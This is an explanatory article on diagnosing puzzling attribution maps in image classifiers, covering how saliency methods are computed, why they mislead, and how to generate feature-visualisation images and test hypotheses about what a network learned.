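# Feature visualisation as a diagnostic for puzzling attribution maps in image classifiers

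## Image classifiers, attribution maps and feature visualisation

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph a label, such as "shovel" or "Siberian husky", from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. No programmer writes the rule that separates a husky from a malamute, so anyone who wants to know the rule has to work it out from the trained network.

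An attribution map is a heat map over a single photograph that scores each part of the picture by its contribution to a chosen output, such as the score for "shovel". Many papers call it a saliency map. Feature visualisation, which needs no photograph, generates an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network, and a person studies the image to learn what that part responds to. When the attribution maps for a class make no sense to the people reading them, generated images can suggest which pattern the network found in the highlighted region, and an experiment can confirm or refute the suggestion.

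### From pixels to probabilities

Most research of this kind uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories as of August 2014. "ImageNet" usually means the smaller set used in the annual competition. The organisers settled its list of 1,000 classes in 2012. It has 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. No class contains another, but many are similar, including 120 breeds of dog.

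Each image has one label, and when the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found only five labelling mistakes. But the images come from Flickr and search engines, and the annotators had instructions to accept them regardless of clutter. On average, one instance of the labelled object fills 35.8% of the frame, and much of the rest is lawn, sky, hands or other objects. A network trained only on labels gets no information about which pixels the label refers to, so it can learn to recognise an object partly by whatever reliably appears with it.

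A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The numbers a layer produces are called its activations.

Each layer of a convolutional network runs the same small pattern detectors at every position of the image. The layer's activations form a block with three axes, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) draws as a cube. Two axes correspond to positions in the image, and the third runs over the detectors, or channels. A single cell of the block, often called a neuron, holds the response of one channel at one position. The responses of one channel across all positions give a coarse map of where that detector fired, and the responses of all channels at one position show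 everything the layer detected there.

These blocks can be large. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a modest network with 64 channels in its first convolutional layer and 256 in each of the next four. GoogLeNet, a Google network used in many of the early examples, has more than 5,000 channels in nine layers, according to *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretability. The early layers of such a network respond to edges and simple textures, later layers to more complicated textures, and the last convolutional layers to objects and parts of objects. A feature is the visual pattern that a channel, or a combination of channels, responds to.

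The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. It is a raw score with no fixed scale. A function called softmax turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

Here S_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suggest thinking of a logit as the evidence for a class, and of a probability as how likely the class is given all the evidence. For example, with only three classes and logits of 5 for husky, 4 for malamute and 1 for shovel, husky gets a probability of about 72%. If the malamute logit drops to 1, the husky probability rises to about 96%, although the evidence for husky has not changed. An explanation of the husky probability may therefore show why the classifier found little evidence for malamute rather than why it found evidence for husky, which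 is one reason researchers often work with the logit.

Most of the early cases in this field came from convolutional networks, but researchers now also study vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with information from all the other patches through an operation called attention. Its activations still form a block, with the patches as positions and the list entries as channels.

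Position less obviously still means anything in a transformer, since information can travel across the whole image from the first layer on. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that it does, at least until the last layer. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, one channel of the fifth layer responded to almost all the patches of gravel and barely responded to the lizard. In the last layer, the responses spread fairly evenly over the image, and nearly every patch carried information about the whole image. To check this, the researchers took the part of the network that normally predicts the class from a special summary token and applied it, without retraining, to single patches after the last layer. It still classified 75.75% of the validation images correctly on average, against 84.20% for the intact network.

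### Where and what

An attribution method starts from a trained network, one image and one output. The version in the 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues is about the simplest there is. The logit of a class is a complicated function of the pixels, but close to a given photograph I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The vector w has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. The size of an entry measures how strongly a small change in that value would affect the class score. For each pixel, the map shows the size of the largest of its three entries, ignoring sign. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to adjust the weights. Other methods change the image and measure the effect. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts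 of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed.

Feature visualisation generates an image that activates a chosen target in a network, which can be a neuron, a channel, a layer or the logit of a class. The computer starts from an image such as random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the target's activation. The result is not tied to any particular photograph. Simonyan and colleagues already distinguished their generated images, which represented a class as the network had learned it, from their saliency maps, which represented a class in one picture.

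Attribution is usually said to show "where" and feature visualisation "what". Knowing only the "where" can leave a wrong prediction unexplained. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) examined a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, had classified as a shovel. An ordinary attribution map highlighted parts of the picture, but there was no shovel in them, so the map didn't explain the error. The researchers then broke the network's activations down into recurring patterns, two of which accounted for most of the decision. One was dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and the other was ski trousers, which people tend to wear when they clear snow from a driveway. The astronaut's legs had evidently activated the ski-trouser pattern.

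Correct predictions can be just as hard to explain. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a bird species classifier whose heat maps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so the maps for different birds look almost identical. The maps don't show whether the classifier used colour, the shape of a body part or the texture of the plumage, which are the features that distinguish species.

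Many channels may be active at any one position in the block of activations. An attribution map over positions adds up their contributions, so, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out, the map does not show which individual channels contributed. Feature visualisation shows what activates a channel, but not whether that channel played any part in a given decision.

One way to find out what a channel in an image classifier responds to is to search the dataset for the photographs that activate it most, which researchers call natural examples. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that these can be ambiguous. If a channel responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch caused the response. An image generated from scratch to maximise the activation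 should contain a branch only if branches raise it. This is the main argument for generating images, and it is a good one, though researchers dispute how much such images reveal about how a network handles ordinary photographs.

### Origins of the two methods

Nguyen and colleagues trace feature visualisation back to neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call a picture that makes a cell fire the cell's preferred stimulus.

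A computer can calculate which change to an artificial network's input would raise a unit's activation, so there is no need to try pictures one after another. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) turned this into a method, which they named activation maximisation, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They used small networks of two types that have since gone out of fashion, deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders, which learn mainly from unlabelled data. They trained them on handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, and patches of nature photographs, 12 pixels square. For each unit they ran the search from nine random starting points, and were surprised that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. When they fed one unit's pattern to the other units, it usually activated its own unit far more than the rest.

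This finding suggested that a unit has one dominant pattern, which a single image could show, but it did not fully hold in bigger networks. In GoogLeNet, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies.

Convolutional networks dated from around 1989, but in 2012 one of them won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. The following year, Simonyan and colleagues published a paper that included both attribution maps and feature visualisation. Their network had learned from labels, so they knew which output belonged to which class and could generate an image for any class directly. In networks that learn without labels, someone first has to find out which unit, if any, stands for the class. The saliency maps located objects well enough that the group entered them in the competition's task of drawing a box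 around the object. With five guesses allowed, they missed in 46.4% of cases. The winner missed in 29.9%, but had trained on marked object positions, which the Simonyan network had not.

For some years afterwards, some papers used "feature visualization" for what is now called attribution. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the two as separate threads of research. They said that feature visualisation generates examples to find out what a network or a part of it responds to, whereas attribution studies which part of an example is responsible for an activation. They also wrote that feature visualisation would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined the two a year later. Google Research (2018), announcing that article, said the earlier pictures had not shown how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

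Feature visualisation took longer to work on vision transformers. Ghiasi and colleagues got only noise-like images when they targeted the small internal vectors of the attention layers. They got clear images from the wider layers that follow, where a standard model has 3,072 numbers per patch instead of 768. They then repeated this on 38 transformer models. In the model they studied most closely for how features change across layers, the features progressed from textures to parts to whole objects, much as in convolutional networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) reported that the 2017 method failed on large modern networks, both convolutional and transformer, and proposed a replacement. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) proposed a single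 framework for both architectures.

Researchers still use photographs, as well as generated images, to visualise features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows each feature through the patches of real images that activate it most, because a feature in an early layer may respond to only one patch in an image.

### The procedure in five steps

Used together on a class that a network handles in some unclear way, the two methods give the following procedure.

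1. A puzzling map. Someone computes attribution maps for photographs of the class and cannot see why the highlighted regions should count as evidence for it.

2. A check of the map. The fault may lie with the attribution method. Some methods produce similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights, and a map of that sort explains nothing. A quick check is to cover the highlighted region and see whether the class score falls.

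3. Generated images. The researcher generates images for the class logit, and then for the channels that contributed most in the highlighted region, and usually puts natural examples next to them.

4. A hypothesis. The pictures have to become a statement that could be false. For the astronaut it might read: this network treats padded trousers as evidence for a shovel.

5. A test. The researcher changes the image, or switches off the feature inside the network, and compares the result with what the hypothesis predicts. Other photographs of people in padded trousers should also score higher for "shovel" than the same photographs with the trousers painted out.

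*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) shows why the fifth step is worth doing, even when a hypothesis from the fourth fits the pictures and already feels like an explanation. The paper explains each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes by six patterns, shown as small crops from real photographs. To test an explanation, Herdt and Otero Baguer took the six crops only from photographs that the network had assigned to other classes, stacked them into one image and gave it to the network. For "basketball", the crops came from pictures the network had labelled as a balloon, a racket, a wooden spoon, a rugby ball and, twice, a volleyball. The network classified the combined image as a basketball.

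The test succeeded for 710 classes with patterns from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50, but for only 300 with patterns from an earlier layer. The Alaskan malamute failed at the earlier layer, even when the crops could come from photographs that the network had correctly classified as malamutes. The six crops showed convincing pieces of a sled dog and were almost indistinguishable from those for the Siberian husky. The network's top prediction for the combined image was "Eskimo dog".

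## Why an attribution map can be puzzling

An attribution map can look odd because of how it was calculated, even when the classifier is ordinary. Generated images help only when the classifier causes the oddness, so it makes sense to rule out the calculation first.

### How the maps are computed

The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues gives each colour value x_i of a photograph x the score

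∂S_c/∂x_i

usually without its sign. A large gradient marks a pixel that could change the logit, which is not quite the same as a pixel that produced it.

Gradient times input multiplies that score by the colour value itself:

x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

Gradient × input scores each input value x_i by multiplying it by the gradient of the output with respect to x_i. According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), this approximates, to first order, how the output would change if x_i were set to zero. If the network's input codes black as zero, a black pixel therefore always scores zero, even if the network depends on it.

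Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, usually a black image, and fades in the photograph in a straight line:

(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. The pixel scores add up to S_c(x) − S_c(x′), the whole difference in class score between the photograph and the baseline. This property is called completeness.

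Grad-CAM works on a layer's activations instead of on pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the last convolutional layer and gave each channel k one weight, the average gradient of the logit over all Z positions of that channel's activations A^k:

g_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

The score at position (i, j) is then

max(0, Σ_k g_k A^k_ij)

Grad-CAM sets negative values in its map to zero, which removes positions where the evidence counts against the class. Without this step, the maps sometimes spread to other objects in the picture. A Grad-CAM map has only as many cells as the layer it is computed from has positions, which is 14 by 14 for VGG, a common convolutional network.

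Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a patch p and records the drop in the score:

S_c(x) − S_c(x with p covered)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covering a Pomeranian's face with a grey square changed the prediction to "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel of the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, calls this method of covering parts of an image intuitive and useful, but notes that it takes hundreds of network runs per photograph and that the shape and fill of the patch are arbitrary.

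### A blank map from a simple model

These formulas can disagree completely about a model that anyone can understand. Suppose a network scores "car" by

f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

where a and b measure, from 0 to 1, how clearly each of two wheels is visible. One wheel is enough for the full score. In a photograph with both wheels in plain view, a = b = 1 and f = 1. The baseline is a picture with no wheels, a = b = 0.

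At this point a + b is 2, well above the limit of 1. A slight change in either wheel doesn't change the score, so both gradients are zero, and so are their products with the input. Occluding a single wheel also gives zero, because f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the same holds for the other wheel. All three methods therefore give a blank map, even though the network's score depends only on the wheels.

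Integrated gradients follows the path a = b = α. Along it the score is min(1, 2α), which rises until α = 0.5 and then stays flat. The gradient for each wheel is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each wheel gets

(1 − 0) · (0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0) = 0.5

and the two scores add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, as completeness requires.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrated this effect, called saturation, with a small network. In a real photograph the map would rarely be blank. Software usually rescales a map so that its largest value appears bright, and with the wheels at zero, that value may be a trivial gradient in the background. Someone reading the map would then look for a shortcut that does not exist. Grad-CAM also relies on gradients, so saturation after its chosen layer can distort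 its maps in the same way.

Integrated gradients is not always right either. If the score is min(a, b), which needs both inputs, and a = 1 and b = 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to a. The Shapley value, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

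If a and b can only be 0 or 1, min(1, a + b) is logical OR and min(a, b) is logical AND. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used datasets built from such rules, where the information needed for each classification is known. Every method they analysed missed some of that information in some scenarios.

### Four puzzles and their causes

Sometimes the map highlights something other than the object, such as grass, a hand or a logo. The obvious suspicion is that the model relies on a shortcut, or at least uses context. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, an image of a cabbage butterfly, the leaf under the insect also received attribution, and they thought the context might well contribute to the prediction.

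But the method can also highlight a cue that the network never learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, started with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none. Networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher dog score than a random cat picture, was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class.

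The researchers then computed maps with five methods, including integrated gradients. All five highlighted the watermark in every network, even those trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to its area, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps. The study used only two classes, ignored the sign of the scores, and did not test Grad-CAM or occlusion. For the methods it did test, though, a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that the network uses it as a shortcut. Maps can also miss a cue that matters. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used a planted patch to demonstrate that a map cannot highlight a cue whose absence drove the prediction.

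A map can also highlight the object without showing whether its shape, colour or texture mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their method, Grad-CAM, easily located the cat in a photograph, but the coarse map did not show why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular. The network may use stripes, or it may use fur and ears common to all cats, and the map would highlight the same region either way. This is partly because Grad-CAM adds up the channels and has few cells. A finer grid would separate the ears from the flank, but not the colour of a patch of fur from its texture, because they occupy the same pixels. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that people guess at what the map does not show.

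People may misjudge what a network relied on even when the candidates are in different parts of the picture. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at saliency maps for pictures with a caption written on them and judged whether the image or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

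Other maps are diffuse, with speckles or a faint glow over the whole image. The model may be using evidence from the whole image, since the evidence for a class such as "valley" can be everywhere. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists this as one of three competing explanations of noise, along with saturation and gradients that change abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

Two later papers traced regular speckle to particular operations inside the network. In an example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a 2-by-2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves two pixels at a time across a 16-by-16 image whose pixels all equal one. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 for a quarter of the pixels and 1 for the rest, which forms a regular pattern even though the image is blank. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) attributes similar noise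 to max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Replacing it with averaging in a ResNet removed much of the fine-grained noise in the gradients. Such patterns correctly reflect the network's arithmetic but are unrelated to the picture's content. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the maps of many copies of the photograph with random noise added.

The last puzzle is a map that looks the same for every class. This can happen because the classes share features, such as the sea around both a tiger shark and a great white shark. The attribution method can also be the cause. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Selvaraju and colleagues found that it gave nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in one photograph, while Grad-CAM separated them. The display can also hide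 differences between maps. According to *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019), guided backpropagation maps for different classes can differ only in the size of their values, and rescaling each map to the same range of colours removes that difference.

Grad-CAM can also fail to distinguish between classes. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, computed maps of ImageNet photographs for each image's two most probable classes and compared the top 5% of pixels in each map. On ResNet-50, they could not show that the typical overlap was below half for Grad-CAM or for three of its four relatives. That alone proves little, since the two classes often look alike and are both plausible labels for the same object. The results on DenseNet-201 are more informative, because all the methods passed this test at the last convolutional layer, but Grad-CAM and the same three relatives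 failed it at the normalisation layer that follows. The network was the same, so the choice of layer must have made the difference.

Sometimes the grid is too small. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, classified defects on silicon wafers from images 64 pixels wide. The last stage of one of their networks, Swin-Tiny, had 2 by 2 positions, so a Grad-CAM map had only four cells with which to distinguish nine classes.

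### Checks before generating an image

The best-known check is to give the network random weights and compute the map again. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps from the output layer down to the input. It also randomised single layers while keeping the others intact. A separate test trained networks on small datasets of digits and clothing with shuffled labels, until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change substantially in all these cases.

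Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, but guided backpropagation maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM maps also barely changed. This method multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add fine detail, and Selvaraju and colleagues had recommended it because it brought out the tiger cat's stripes.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible after several blocks had lost their trained weights, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the photograph appears in the map regardless of what the network computes. Someone who looks only at the map's brightness could easily mistake it for a real explanation.

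Failing the test does not always discredit a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Some new methods still fail the original test. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from a new method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of a VGG16 were given random weights. A puzzling pattern that survives random weights is not evidence of anything the network learned, and a map whose pattern disappears has passed only a minimal test.

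Running a second method takes little compute, but its agreement or disagreement with the first must be interpreted carefully. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output, and whether they use the same baseline and the same way of removing features. In the example of the two wheels, the gradient correctly shows that a small change would not affect the score, while integrated gradients correctly shows that the wheels raised the score from its baseline. A vote among methods cannot settle the matter either. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods with completeness and linearity, which include integrated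 gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They also found that running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can work better, once it is clear what one wants to know.

The simplest experiment of that kind is to cover the highlighted region. If the score hardly changes, either the region was unimportant or something else in the picture, like the other wheel, was sufficient. Covering several regions together as well as separately can help distinguish these cases. If the score falls, the cause may be that the network had never seen a photograph with a grey hole in it, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that the result depends on the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether one measures the predicted class or the correct one.

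Jia and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters. They blacked out the pixels of each wafer image from most to least important and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. On a scale where lower is better, a vision transformer with maps from its attention layers scored 0.211, and three other networks with Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order reversed. With blacked-out pixels, maps from RISE, which covers random parts of the image many times, scored about 0.1 for every network, better than all the other maps. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the network, the attribution method and the replacement, so an occlusion check should use at least two kinds of replacement.

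The remaining check is to compute maps for other classes on the same photograph. The runner-up class is a poor choice because it may legitimately rest on the same evidence. *There and Back Again* (2020) instead compared the most probable class with the least probable one. In a VGG16, Grad-CAM's maps for these two classes were negatively correlated, as one would hope. All the maps should share one colour scale, or the display may hide the difference.

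### When only one class looks odd

Suppose the maps for "shovel" look strange and those for the other classes look sensible. All the classes share every layer of the network except the final set of weights, and the same calculation produced all the maps. A fault that affects every map, such as speckle from max-pooling, cannot explain why only the shovel maps look strange. This is a good reason to suspect the model and the photographs of shovels it was trained on.

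A puzzling pattern that recurs across images of one class is not conclusive evidence about the network, because some faults of the attribution method depend on the picture. If photographs of a class often contain lettering or sharp edges, the watermark experiment suggests that many methods will highlight these whatever the network has learned. Black objects vanish from integrated gradients maps that use a black baseline. Saturation is more likely for a class whose photographs contain several cues that are each sufficient on their own.

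Computing the shovel map on photographs of other classes, and the maps of other classes on photographs of shovels, helps to separate these cases. If the same photographs give strange maps for every class, the cause is probably the photographs or the method. If the shovel maps are strange on other photographs too, the cause is more likely to be something the network learned about shovels. Saturation can also be specific to one logit, however, so this result should be checked with integrated gradients.

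Chance can also produce puzzling maps. Anyone who looks through 1,000 classes with a handful of photographs each will find a few that look strange. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that most work on shortcuts with attribution maps examines images one at a time, without statistical tests over a whole dataset. Its method divides every image into the same blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings of different models across the dataset. Even without such tests, one can choose the photographs at random and decide beforehand what will count as odd.

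Sensible-looking maps do not show that the network uses appropriate features for the other classes either. If a network distinguished huskies from malamutes by the colour of their collars, its attribution maps would highlight the dog's neck, and hardly anyone would find that puzzling.

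## How an image is generated for a class

To generate an image for "shovel", a computer fills a frame with random noise, runs it through the network and reads off the shovel logit, which is usually low. A backward pass then gives the same gradient that a gradient map displays, but here the computer uses it to alter the image, with a small step in the direction that raises the logit:

x_new = x + ε · ∂S_c(x)/∂x

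ε is the step size. The computer repeats the step many times, and only the image changes, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps per image, Zhu and Cangelosi 1,000. Since every step follows the local slope, the search ends near some peak of the score, which need not be the highest one.

Most methods add a second term:

x* = argmax_x [L(x) − λR(x)]

The result, x*, is the image that maximises the expression in brackets. L is the objective, the activation the researcher wants to raise. R, the regulariser, penalises images that differ from photographs in some measurable way, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the activation. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit for L and the sum of the squared pixel values for R, which discourages extreme colours.

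A linear model, S_c = wᵀx + b, has no best image without a penalty, because more contrast always gives a higher score. With the squared penalty, the best image is x* = w/(2λ), which is the signed gradient map w with its contrast set by λ. In a deep network, the gradient changes after every step, so the image can build up structures that no single gradient map contains.

If the target is a channel instead of a class, L is the sum of the channel's responses over all positions. In a vision transformer, Ghiasi and colleagues summed one entry of the activations over all patches. Some recent work targets the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *SALVE* (2025) and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*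 (2026) generate images for such features with the methods described below.

### Logit or probability

For a class, L can be the logit or the probability, and the choice affects the picture. As with the husky and the malamute, a probability can rise merely because a rival's logit falls, and a search can exploit this. If a target and a single rival both have a logit of 2, the target's probability is 0.5. Now the search changes the image so that the rival's logit falls to −3 while the target's stays at 2:

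e² / (e² + e⁻³) ≈ 0.993

The probability of a class can rise because a rival's logit falls, even if the image contains no new evidence for the class itself. With two classes, lowering the rival's logit by 2 changes the probability as much as raising the target's by 2. An image that maximises the probability of "shovel" might therefore mainly lack whatever the network associates with similar tools. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit for this reason. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were poor.

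*Feature Visualization* mentions a second possible reason for the poor images, which is that the probability is harder to optimise. Its gradient, as Nguyen and colleagues write it out, is

∂P_c/∂x = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_j P_j ∂S_j/∂x)

With 1,000 classes and a noise image, the class probability P_c may be around 0.001, which makes the whole gradient tiny. The logarithm of the probability has the same gradient without the factor P_c. Nguyen and colleagues report that using it works well, but *Feature Visualization* reports that a similar trick gave no improvement over the plain probability.

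An image generated to maximise the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, can also strongly activate "impala", another antelope, and the impala logit may even end up higher. Such an image shows what counts as evidence for a hartebeest, but not what distinguishes one from an impala. To see the difference, one can maximise the hartebeest logit while minimising the impala logit. It makes sense to use the same output for the generated image as for the puzzling attribution map, because otherwise the image may show features that are irrelevant to the output the map explains.

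### Why the first result is noise

Without a regulariser, the method typically produces images that people can't recognise. Nguyen and colleagues generated an image for "bell pepper" from a random start, using CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but it looked like coloured noise to people.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that changing any one of them across its whole range moves the logit by 0.001. If the search shifts every value by a hundredth of its range in the direction that raises the logit, the total increase is 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5, yet a person would hardly notice the change to the image. That direction can differ from one pixel to the next, so many such steps add up to a fine-grained, high-frequency pattern instead of a shape. When the search starts from a photograph, the same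 process can produce an adversarial example, such as a picture of a school bus that the network labels "ostrich".

Part of the pattern comes from pooling and from filters that move several pixels at a time, which leave a checkerboard in the gradient, just as they leave speckle in gradient maps. According to *Feature Visualization*, nobody fully understands the rest. The network does respond to this noise, but photographs don't contain it, so it does little to explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a shovel.

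### Four remedies

Frequency penalties target the noise directly. The most common is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The first row resembles noise and the second an edge, so the penalty favours the edge. But a flat grey row has a total variation of 0, so the penalty also softens real edges. Blurring the image after each step softens them too. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, reduces the problem slightly.

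Before each step of the search, the computer shifts, rescales and rotates the image at random. This favours images that still score highly for the class after they have moved a little. A checkerboard that depends on exact alignment with the network's filters loses its effect when it moves by one pixel, but an ear remains recognisable. *Feature Visualization* padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. For vision transformers, Ghiasi and colleagues combined shifts with random colour changes, added noise and a total variation penalty. *SALVE* still uses random transformations, together with total variation and the squared penalty.

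The third remedy changes how the computer stores the image. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the frame to fine ones a few pixels wide. In the Fourier parametrisation, the search adjusts a list of wave coefficients z instead of pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, and the weights w amplify the broad ones. The computer can still produce any image, so in principle the best image is the same as before. But broad shapes now form faster than fine noise, so the search may reach a different peak. *Feature Visualization* also stores the colours in a form that removes the correlations between red, green and blue that are typical of photographs. The paper leaves open whether these changes only speed up the search or also change where it ends.

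Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained a similar effect without waves. They built the image as a sum of grids P_r, from a single cell up to 224 by 224 cells, all enlarged to full size:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

The tanh function keeps the pixel values in the valid range. A cell in a coarse grid covers many pixels and receives the sum of their gradients. Opposing gradients cancel, while gradients that agree add up to a large step. This approach, combined with random shifts and added noise, produced recognisable scenes from CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. The images had a share of fine detail close to that of natural photographs, although the method uses no trained image generator. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopted the technique because an unconstrained search produces images that depend on the quirks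 of one model and carry little meaning for other models.

The last remedy is a learned image generator. A generator G is a network trained to turn a short code h into a realistic picture, and the search looks for the best code instead of the best pixels:

h* = argmax_h [L(G(h)) − R(h)]

In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the code has 4,096 numbers, and every candidate is an image that the generator can produce. *DEXTER* (2025) restricts the search further by searching for the words of a text prompt, from which Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, generates the image.

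### What a stronger prior costs

A preference for some images over others that does not come from the network under study is called a prior. Even a simple penalty contains one. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that maximising L − λR amounts to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(L(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

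The second factor is the prior. A total variation penalty favours smooth images, so a smooth patch of colour may come from the penalty rather than from the network.

Stronger priors give clearer pictures, but they also make it harder to tell what the network contributed. With penalties alone, an image for "bell pepper" often contains several pieces of shiny green skin scattered over the frame. The network may never have learned the shape of a whole pepper, or it may have learned the shape but adding another piece of skin was easier for the search than arranging one complete pepper. A generator trained on photographs tends to produce a whole pepper in either case, so its clearer picture doesn't show which explanation is right.

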